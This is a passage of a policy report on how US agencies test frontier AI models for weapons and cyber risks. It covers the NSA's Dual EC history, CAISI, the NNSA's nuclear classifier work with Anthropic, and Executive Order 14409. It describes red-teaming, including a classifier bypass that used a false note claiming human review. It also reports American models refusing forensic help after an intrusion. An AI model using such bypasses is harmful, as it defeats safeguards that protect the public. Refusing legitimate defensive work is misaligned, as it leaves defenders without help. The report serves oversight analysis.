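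The back door would have worked in practice. In 2014 Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and other researchers substituted their own points in several software libraries and used a small computing cluster to attack connections made with those libraries. They broke one version of RSA's library in less than three seconds and another in about an hour. Microsoft's took up to three hours.

Richard George, by then retired from the NSA, defended Dual EC that year. He said the NSA had wanted it for its own use, had expected everyone else to avoid something so slow, and had been happy for others to choose their own points. The payment Reuters reported is hard to reconcile with the second claim, and the certification rules undercut the third. No public document proves that the NSA kept *d*, but the secret origin of the points, the blocked alternative and the leaked memos together make a deliberate back door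 by far the most likely explanation.

NIST advised against using Dual EC within days of the 2013 reports. It dropped the generator from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014 and from the final version in June 2015, almost eight years after the conference warning.

### The 2014 review and the rules that followed

NIST also asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine how it made encryption standards. The committee convened a panel of experts in May 2014 and reported in July. The experts blamed the weak standard on NIST's limited expertise in some areas of cryptography and its excessive trust in the NSA, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014). Emails and drafts from the time support their conclusion. In a note on one draft, Kelsey admitted that the mathematics was beyond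 his competence and asked for help from colleagues or "one of the NSA guys".

The committee said that NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted", using its own staff or outside cryptographers, as quoted in FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). The committee did not ask NIST to stop consulting the NSA, but recommended that it seek changes to the legal requirement to work with the agency wherever this hindered NIST's independence. Hiring more cryptographers would cost money, and the committee's chairman called the whole task "mission impossible" with the resources NIST had.

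In March 2016, NIST published new rules for cryptographic standards, with nine principles that included transparency, openness and global acceptability, according to FedScoop's *NIST ups transparency in new crypto standards*. A draft from the previous year had promised that NIST would identify any algorithm or guideline that came from the NSA. This disclosure would have mattered for Dual EC, because the 2006 standard listed only NIST authors.

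The rules were meant to guide all of NIST's future encryption standards, so they should have covered the three it issued in August 2024 to withstand attacks by quantum computers. That does not prove NIST followed them in every respect. NIST chose the methods through an open competition in which researchers around the world attacked one another's designs. In 2022 two researchers broke one of the later candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The NSA's role was harder to see, and Bernstein, who had worked on several of the competing designs, sued NIST that year for records of its dealings with the agency.

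An intelligence agency can improve or weaken a civilian standard, and the NSA seems to have done both with DES. Outsiders could eventually tell the improvements from the weaknesses by studying the published algorithms. They learned much less about the agency's reasons, which came out through declassification and leaks. An earlier release of the NSA's history had blacked out the passage about the 48-bit key. Researchers have no comparable way to check the classified benchmark the NSA uses for AI models.

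## Testing AI models for weapons-related uses in the United States

NIST and the NSA also work together on AI through CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, which is part of NIST. CAISI tests whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. It uses automated question sets and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model as an attacker would. Developers take part voluntarily. Civilian bodies have done most of the testing on public record, and the NSA's part mainly concerns cyberattacks.

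### How NSM-25 divided the work

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), issued on 24 October 2024, divided AI testing among several agencies. It made the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, the government's main contact for AI developers. The institute would lead unclassified testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous models. The NSA would run classified tests of cyber capabilities. The Department of Energy, mainly through the NNSA, would lead all testing for nuclear and radiological risks.

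The Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute were to plan the classified tests for chemical and biological weapons jointly, with no single agency in the lead. They were also to consult the Department of Defense.

The main deadlines ran from the date of the memorandum:

- By 21 February 2025 (120 days), the NSA was to have a way of quickly testing whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Department of Energy was to "seek to develop" a similar capability for nuclear and radiological risks.
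- By 22 April (180 days), the institute was to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, and to issue guidance for developers. The Department of Energy was to complete its initial evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it.
- By 22 May (210 days), the three planning bodies were to have a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests.
- By 21 July (270 days), the Department of Energy was to set up a pilot project with facilities for those tests. It and the institute were also each to send the president a first annual report on their findings.

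All these dates fell after President Trump took office in January 2025. The reports were for the president and the roadmap was for his national security adviser. Neither had to be published, so outsiders cannot easily tell which the agencies delivered. The institute has tested more than two models since then, but its published total does not show whether it met the April deadline.

Agencies that tested models had to share their results with the institute within 30 days. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally pass the finding to the developer, with any recommendations. This arrangement spared companies from dealing with several departments that might want different things. It also meant that the NSA's influence over a release would usually depend on a civilian body that could recommend changes but not order them.

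The plans for chemical and biological testing were the least developed. One difficulty was that if a laboratory tested whether a model's instructions would produce a dangerous pathogen, a foreign government might mistake the work for part of a weapons programme. The White House told the planners to include safeguards against that misunderstanding. The Department of Homeland Security was to supply information about threats and help interpret the results. Congress has since agreed to dismantle the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and it is unclear who would now take on these tasks.

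The agencies also described their roles somewhat differently from NSM-25. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) listed coordinating chemical and biological assessments across the government among the department's tasks, but the memorandum had divided the planning among three bodies.

Testing for biological misuse matters because people may already be attempting it. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Government experts could also judge whether Claude's answers would have worked.

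In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced NSM-25, along with "associated guidance". The new memorandum's public text mainly concerns the government's own use of AI and does not divide weapons-related testing of models among agencies, though it provides for a classified annex. Testing can continue without NSM-25, because CAISI has its own agreements with developers, and Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on frontier AI, gives the NSA a separate role. But the rescission removed the clearest public statement of the NNSA's duty to test models for nuclear risks.

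### The TRAINS taskforce

The institute announced TRAINS, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce, on 20 November 2024, less than a month after NSM-25. The institute chairs it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* gives the other founding members:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI;
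- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
- Homeland Security and its cyber-defence agency, CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) names laboratories including the weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The taskforce's founding list did not include the CIA or ODNI.

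TRAINS was to develop new tests and benchmarks, carry out joint risk assessments and hold red-teaming exercises. Its subjects included nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST does not name the new ones, and the growth may be modest, since the main list in the original announcement already had six departments and agencies.

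Members of the TRAINS taskforce do some work together. In May 2026 NIST said that evaluators from across the government could take part in CAISI's tests and regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. There is less evidence of work by the taskforce itself. NIST's announcements mention no completed benchmark or risk assessment. They also mention no budget or staff for the taskforce, and each member is expected to contribute its own experts and equipment.

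Unusually, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory named its representatives on the TRAINS taskforce (PNNL, 2024). They were Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before release and judge whether people could use them for harm. Both already had other responsibilities at the laboratory, so they probably worked on TRAINS part-time.

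TRAINS may have the same problem as the Biodefense Coordination Team, which also borrowed people from many agencies and struggled because some of them could not spare anyone full-time. TRAINS may also have produced classified assessments. The institute set it up to carry out NSM-25, so the taskforce's legal basis is less certain now that the White House has rescinded that memorandum. NIST last described TRAINS as active in May 2026, a month before the memorandum was rescinded.

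### The NNSA's nuclear tests with Anthropic

The best-documented weapons testing began in April 2024, six months before NSM-25, when NNSA staff started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it to help develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

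The NNSA could not freely share the classified knowledge that Anthropic's staff would have needed to judge every answer themselves. Anthropic describes how the testing was organised but does not report how much information its models could provide about making nuclear weapons.

The two organisations then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones much as an email filter sorts out spam. They did so in four steps:

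1. After a year of red teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the most sensitive details out so that Anthropic's staff could use the list.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. Anthropic generated test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, from examples the NNSA had provided. There were more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Using artificial prompts protected the privacy of Claude's users.
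4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly. Anthropic made changes in response, and they repeated the process.

In the preliminary results, which Anthropic published in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

These results are good, but they come from a small test that differed a lot from real use. The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. These errors made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been harmful. If the test used around 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have an almost one in ten chance of flagging none of those 80.

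Even a low rate of false alarms matters when real threats are rare. Suppose 100 out of every 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are genuine attempts to get help with a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch about 95 of the genuine attempts but also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so roughly nine out of ten flags would be false.

The test may also have made the classifier look somewhat better than it was. Anthropic used the artificial prompts to both train and test the classifier, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). A classifier usually does better on prompts that resemble its training examples than on new questions from real people.

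Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real conversations. During a period of heavy news coverage of the Middle East, it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing current events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, showed that these conversations were harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well in real use but does not give detection or false-alarm rates for that period.

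The NNSA influenced Anthropic's classifier, because the warning signs it checks for came from government weapons experts. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers.

It is uncertain whether the partnership has continued. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models (Associated Press, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Department of Energy then said it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The dispute over military use therefore put a programme intended to prevent misuse by others at risk.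 Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the NNSA's help, but it would have trouble checking a new model's nuclear knowledge.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

Most of the government's formal access to unreleased models comes through CAISI. In August 2024, while it was still the AI Safety Institute, it signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The agreements are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

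The testing has led to at least some changes. American and British government testers found several ways around the safety classifiers on Claude, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. For example, a user could get material past a classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic says it fixed this weakness. Its account does not separate the American contribution from the British one, and a company has an interest in describing problems it has already solved, but the example is specific enough to count as evidence that the testing influenced Anthropic's safeguards.

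On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements updated earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not say how many of these evaluations concerned weapons, or how many led a developer to change anything.

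Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have some or all of the safeguards removed. Testers who use only the public version may learn that it refuses dangerous questions, but not what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Testing both versions helps show how much harm the safeguards prevent.

The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) presents as a central feature. This matters most for agencies such as the NSA and NNSA, whose experts can then compare a model's answers with classified information. Permission to run these tests does not show how often they take place.

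CAISI is small for its workload. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government fired one director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. By November, the head of NIST was also acting as CAISI's director, and the centre had stopped publishing its research and changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

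Two former officials said the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political officials could soften or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. Others think a closer link to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, and the effect on safety would depend on whether CAISI remained free to report bad results.

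### Cyber testing and the Mythos exercise

NSM-25 assigned the cyber tests to the NSA's AI Security Center, which works on protecting AI systems. Because the tests were to be classified, there is little public evidence of whether the centre met its February 2025 deadline.

The best evidence of what intelligence agencies have done since is an exercise with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software flaws. Anthropic and several US intelligence agencies used it to look for weaknesses in highly secure government systems, and it found some within hours. An unnamed official described the exercise in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

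Senator Mark Warner gave a more alarming account at a hearing on 11 June 2026. He said the tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems, citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command. The official was more cautious, saying that finding a weakness quickly does not mean the model could exploit it as quickly. The official's account is safer to rely on because Warner's brief remark left out this distinction. The NSA declined to comment.

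The exercise was meant to find and fix weaknesses in government systems, whereas the tests described in NSM-25 were meant to measure how much a model would help an attacker. But an attacker might also be able to use Mythos to find the flaws that defenders can find with it, so the results would be useful for both purposes.

It is less clear whether the exercise changed a decision about the model. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and a more limited model, Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers in response. The Associated Press reports no link between that order and the classified exercise. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists objected that other models could do similar work and that the restriction would hurt defenders.

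In October 2026 the NSA, CISA and NIST also jointly published ten voluntary practices for AI developers, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover incidents during training and testing in which AI agents get around their operators' controls without being told to, so they concern loss of control rather than misuse.

### The five markers for each agency

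The table covers only the testing of models for weapons-related uses.

| Agency | Duty | Resources | Product | Rehearsal | Influence | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (civilian) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Active |
| NNSA (civilian) | Yes, until June 2026 | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Active |
| Homeland Security, including CISA (civilian) | Yes, until June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nominal |
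| NSA | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Narrowly active |
| Rest of the Department of Defense | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nominal |
| ODNI and CIA | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nominal |

This report treats red teaming as part of the agencies' actual work rather than as a rehearsal. In a rehearsal, officials would practise responding to a bad test result. For instance, they might have to decide whom to call if, a week before its planned release, a model gave accurate instructions for making a nerve agent. A developer could ignore the officials' advice, so the exercise would be more useful because they would need to know what they could do next.

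The NSA's rating is the least certain. The agency had a specific duty and a dedicated office, and its director reportedly knew of the Mythos results, which suggests that the agency took part in the exercise or at least received the findings. If other intelligence agencies did the work, the NSA would meet only two of the markers for testing, based on the public record.

NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude, but it is unclear whether this was their main job or an addition to it, so the table lists the agency's resources as unknown. The NNSA still meets enough markers without counting resources.

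The low rating for the rest of the Defense Department is more surprising. The department runs a large chemical and biological defence programme, yet NSM-25 only required other agencies to consult it about classified tests in those fields. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has a place on TRAINS, but that does not show what the office contributes. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Salem notes. Those contracts were for using AI in military work, so they are not evidence that the department tests whether the models would help someone else build a weapon.

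NSM-25 gave ODNI specific duties, including identifying weak points in the AI supply chain that foreign governments might attack. Those duties concerned protecting American AI companies, and the memorandum gave neither ODNI nor the CIA a named role in testing models for weapons risks. Either agency may have joined TRAINS since 2024 or taken part in the Mythos exercise, so their low rating is based on the public record and could change if the government released more information.

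## The NSA and the designation of covered frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the NSA its largest formal role in governing AI so far. The agency's director decides when a model is good enough at hacking to count as a covered frontier model, and the developer can then give the government access to it before release. Three days later, in a national security memorandum (NSPM-11), Trump told the NSA and similar agencies to adopt advanced models quickly, so the NSA judges models that it also wants to use.

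### What Executive Order 14409 sets out

The full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a system that works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, as well as the president's science adviser and NIST.
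2. The NSA's director makes the determination about covered models. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA, and may bring in other defence officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would qualify.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on security, confidentiality and intellectual property.
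5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order's wording leaves it unclear how much the director decides. The sentence that assigns him "such a determination" follows one about the threshold for covered models, so the phrase could refer to the threshold, to each individual model, or to both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. On any of these readings, the Commerce Department has a smaller role than the director. NIST helps to design the system, but the director does not have to consult it about designations, and the order does not mention CAISI, ODNI or the CIA.

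The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, and the public release may come weeks after that. Government testers could therefore finish their work before anyone else outside the company has the model, which is better than starting a review when hundreds of organisations already have access.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI and the NNSA still test for biological, chemical and nuclear misuse under voluntary arrangements. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, proposes similar benchmarks for other fields once models become "sufficiently advanced" in them. But several developers already added safeguards in 2025 out of concern about biological weapons,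 so there is little reason to wait.

Designation is also meant to help defenders get powerful tools. The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and others obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

The Treasury leads a related project, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep them from scanning the same software twice, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which fixes should go out first. The NSA could learn of flaws through the clearinghouse that it would like to exploit. The order does not specify whether such flaws would go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

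Funding for this work is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse.

The order bars the agencies from using its section on frontier models as authority to require a licence, permit or clearance. Developers can decline to take part, and a designation does not let the NSA stop a release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

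### Commerce, the intelligence agencies and the May draft

In early May 2026 the Commerce Department seemed well placed to remain the government's main evaluator of AI models. Five leading American developers had agreements with the department's CAISI. But Anthropic's Mythos had also prompted the administration to consider a compulsory review of models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

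The Washington Post reported that the White House had proposed putting an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence agencies and that Commerce officials were resisting, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, but he also wanted Commerce to have a role.

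Himes makes a persuasive case for giving the NSA access to new models. The agency defends classified networks and needs to know what an attacker with a new model could do to them. But it can receive a model early without also deciding which models need special treatment. Commerce could argue that developers already trusted CAISI with unreleased models, and that CAISI's testers covered biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking.

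The draft order that the White House scrapped in May proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the version Trump signed allows a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* attributes the delay in signing to weeks of conflict inside the White House.

The order was a compromise. It gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models are covered, but developers do not have to take part in the process. It did not create an evaluation centre within the intelligence agencies, and CAISI kept its agreements with developers. The order also left two separate ways for a company to give the government an unreleased model, without explaining how the two relate.

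### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that foreign nationals, including the company's own employees in the United States, could no longer use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

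Trump's administration had promised a voluntary system, but before it existed, the administration withdrew two models from the market. The legal basis was export control law, which limits which foreigners can obtain sensitive American technology. The order's bar on licensing did not prevent the withdrawal, because it applies only to the powers in the order's section on frontier models.

Lutnick reportedly acted after learning that users could get around the safeguards that limited the models' hacking abilities. Officials also worried that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models, according to the America First Policy Institute. Five senators gave a less favourable account in a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They wrote that the department had cited an undisclosed concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". A jailbreak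 gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic had kept its right to offer Claude after government testers found earlier jailbreaks.

Commerce restored access for certain trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. The limit was formally OpenAI's own decision, but the company had a strong reason to cooperate because it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight.

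The Commerce Department issued the restriction and negotiated its end. The NSA's role is unknown. The agency may have supplied technical evidence, but the restriction hurt its own work. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency had lost access to the model by 24 June. If the NSA had been directing the decision, it would probably have protected its own access.

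The senators asked the administration to explain which officials make such decisions, what roles the NSA, CISA and CAISI play, and how a company can appeal. One of them, Mark Warner, sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so the confusion extended to people with clearances. The senators also warned that customers who cannot predict when an American model will become unavailable may turn to Chinese ones. As an example of a related problem, they cited the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had to investigate the attack with a Chinese model because American models kept refusing to help with the forensic work.

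### What was in place after the August deadline

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The announcement concerned the framework for developers and did not confirm that the classified benchmark was ready.

The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) also lists Microsoft. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. This is the best available evidence of who joined, but it is weaker than a signed document or a model in the government's possession. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign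 the agreement soon'* that, as late as 24 June, the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for review.

The administration decided not to publish the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unpublished on 13 October. What outsiders know comes mainly from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios, for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that

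- the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly;
- the government would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them;
- employees would have limited access to a model during the review;
- several officials, rather than one agency, would carry out the review;
- companies should submit versions that are as close to release as possible.

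*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. The phrase "national security risks" could also cover biological weapons, but nothing public suggests that the government has widened the tests.

The request for nearly finished models leaves a gap because developers use their newest models internally for some time before releasing them. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 these internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones. A spy or a malicious employee could misuse one before the NSA knew it existed. The institute suggests that developers disclose a model as soon as it outperforms all their others, or at least report their best internal results every month. If the government tested models earlier, it would have to repeat some of the work, since a developer may change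 a model substantially before release. Monthly reports of test scores would avoid most of this repetition.

It is also unclear who the trusted partners are and whether they can include foreign governments. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that many conversations with developers were under way. He did not name the companies or disclose whether any had provided an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* cautions that his remarks did not show that the programme was fully operational.

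The NSA is again narrowly active by the five markers. The order gives it a specific duty, and its AI Security Center counts as resources. The NSA shares credit with the Treasury and CISA for the framework, which counts as a product. There is no public record of a rehearsal or of the director designating a model, so the agency's influence on a release is unknown.

### Why the framework excludes open-weight models

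The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and modify it. The framework excludes these models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. The White House has not publicly explained the exclusion, but its policies and the design of the programme suggest two reasons.

The administration wants American open models to spread. On the day of the August briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*. Cairncross is one of the officials the NSA's director must consult about designations. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia and an advocate of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the previous week, but there is no evidence that he asked for the exclusion.

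The programme also depends on developers' cooperation. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which have no reason to submit them to an American spy agency. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

This explains why the framework cannot reach Chinese models, but an American developer could easily give the government access to an open model before publishing it. The case for doing so is stronger than for a closed model, because the developer of a closed model that turns out to be dangerous can add safeguards or withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. Once an open model is published, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards.

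The exclusion limits the government's time to prepare more than its knowledge of open models. The NSA can download an open model on the day of release and run its benchmark without anyone's permission, and CAISI has evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But attackers can download the model on the same day, whereas defenders might have had weeks to prepare for a closed model.

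Nolan found that companies disagree about who gains from the exclusion. Some expect open developers to catch up faster because they face fewer hurdles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

### NSPM-11 and the push to adopt AI

NSPM-11 replaced the Biden administration's NSM-25. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from cautious governance to rapid adoption. NSPM-11 directs the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national security organisations to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It also directs them to buy from several suppliers so that no single company becomes indispensable.

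Several of its instructions affect the NSA's position as a judge of models. By early October, the NSA, ODNI and the Defense and Energy Departments were to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft. Through these partnerships, the NSA's AI Security Center can share intelligence about threats, take part in joint red-teaming and help vet staff. The NSA and ODNI were also to submit standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security. These would be useful, though it is unclear whether the agencies met the deadline.

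The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can block, weaken or change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House told the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The two officials can grant exceptions for up to a year, for instance to keep testing a company's models or exchanging threat intelligence with it.

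The memorandum requires the government to respect constitutional rights and privacy law when it uses AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses this requirement as lip service. The loss of NSM-25's weapons-testing duties matters more for catastrophic misuse.

### The NSA as both user and judge

Kosiba said the NSA wants "access to all the models". According to New York Times reporting summarised by Defense One, the agency was already using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to check how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, also wants AI to help analysts sort through the huge quantities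 of data the NSA intercepts.

This experience should make the NSA a better judge of hacking ability. Its staff know what makes a target difficult, and they can tell whether a model has done something new or repeated a known technique. A tester who has worked only on practice targets might miss the difference.

But the same experience gives the agency interests of its own. A low threshold would bring more models under the framework and give the NSA early access to them. The agency might also prefer that a developer leave unfixed a flaw the model has found in foreign networks, or withhold the model from companies that would use it to fix such flaws. The NSA's record on encryption gives outsiders reason to worry, since the agency very probably put a back door into Dual_EC_DRBG while advising on civilian security.

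In March 2026, the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on certain military uses. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, calling the label "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware. Despite the label, the NSA, which is part of the department, obtained exceptions and continued to use Mythos.

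The exceptions suggest that the NSA can separate its technical needs from the department's disputes. They also show how much it wants the model. The agency's director reports to the defence secretary, so Anthropic has to trust that a decision about its models will not depend on the state of its lawsuit. If the director designated an Anthropic model but not a competitor's similar model, the company could not check his reasons, because the threshold is classified.

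The dispute has already affected CAISI, a civilian testing body, which lost its new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April. White House officials had been concerned about his past employment at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Moving the judgement to a civilian agency would therefore not be enough to protect it from politics.

Some features of the process limit the harm the NSA's dual role could do. A designation only opens a voluntary process, three civilian officials have to be consulted, and a developer who distrusts the agency can refuse to take part. These limits would be much weaker if the government began treating refusal as a reason for export controls. The same agency can reasonably use a model and measure its hacking ability, because much of the knowledge needed to measure it comes from use. But that agency is a poor choice to decide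 alone what level of risk is acceptable or which companies should have the model first.

### Secrecy, and the arguments for it

The main criticism of the system is that almost nobody outside it can check it. Merve Hickok, who heads an AI policy group, points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order requires no unclassified reports to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish criteria and keep records that courts and outside experts can eventually review. A small developer cannot tell how close its model is to the threshold, or whether the NSA applies it equally to everyone.

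Conservatives have objected too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That seems exaggerated as a description of the order itself, but less so given what happened to Anthropic ten days later. According to Nolan, Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill to move the work to a civilian agency, where she says people can see and question it.

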